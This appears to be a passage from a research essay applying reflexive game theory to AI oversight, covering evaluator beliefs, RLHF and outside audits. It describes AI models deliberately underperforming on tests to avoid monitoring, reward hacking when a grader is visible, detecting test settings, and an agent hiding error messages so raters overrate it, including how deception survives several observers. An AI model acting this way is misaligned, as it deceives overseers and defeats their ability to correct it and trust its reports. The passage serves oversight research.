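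There is much less evidence that systems act on what an overseer believes about them. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report says a model might deliberately underperform in a test to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The report also acknowledges that models may understand their oversight better than researchers think. The phantom model in the researchers' minds would then understand less about its oversight than the real one does, as in the example of the plant and the inspector. Anthropic presents such underperformance as a possibility and doesn't claim to have observed it.

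It is also unclear what a trained system's payoff is. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the trained version cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It misbehaved more widely when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. In the governor model, the plant dislikes restrictions equally every month, whereas this system's apparent goal depended on whether a grader was visible.

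Novikov expects reflexive games to also be applied to language models, which form beliefs about the beliefs of whoever they are talking to. He has in mind people using awareness structures to control these models. None of his twenty open problems concerns an AI agent that shapes its principal's beliefs, but one is relevant to RLHF. In it, he asks when learning leads to a stable informational equilibrium and which false beliefs survive.

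### Where the fit is poor

A rater with point beliefs is certain either that a silent log means the agent didn't try or that it means a hidden failure. Hiding errors looks worth 3 in the first case and 0, its true value, in the second. The point-type model therefore misses the threshold of 5/6 at which the agent's best policy changes. Developers also hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An overseer who had been certain that such incidents couldn't happen would have had no rule for revising that view.

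**One-off play.** Developers test a model, retrain it and later replace it. In the Moscow theory's repeated games, participants revise their beliefs, but here the overseer also changes the agent. OpenAI notes that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that restarts real, anonymised conversations with a new model to make the test resemble normal use. OpenAI reports that inconsistencies in the simulated replies of software tools can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

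The rater in the installation example has two known explanations for a silent log, but in an open-ended task nobody can list all the explanations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, make this objection to models with hand-specified beliefs, including that of Lang and colleagues. They restate one of Lang's results in a form that holds whatever the evaluator believes. A policy's evaluation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds that of the truly best policy by at least the difference in their true worth. In the installation example, hiding errors has an evaluation error of 1½ and showing them has none, while showing them is truly better by ½.

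*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models evaluators as judging a system by certain features of what it did. In the simplest case, it recommends showing the algorithm that learns from the ratings only what the evaluators saw, so that it can't credit the system for events they never knew about.

Knowing the rater's beliefs doesn't always help a learning algorithm find the best policy. Lang and colleagues gave their algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three cases out of four, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in the fourth case because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback could distinguish the value of the two outcomes.

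The description has a single overseer, whereas an AI developer has many observers, including researchers, raters and automated monitors. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will see selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

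The theory can describe this better than the governor model does, because it allows any number of agents with different observation functions. If the observers compare notes, a deception is stable only if it fits what all of them see, so hiding errors from the log stops working once someone who runs the program talks to someone who reads the log. But observers can be wrong about one another. Suppose the log reader believes that a colleague runs every program and would report a broken one, when the colleague actually runs one in ten. The log reader will take the colleague's silence as evidence that a program works and stop looking for hidden errors, even though the system did nothing to create the mistaken belief about the colleague.
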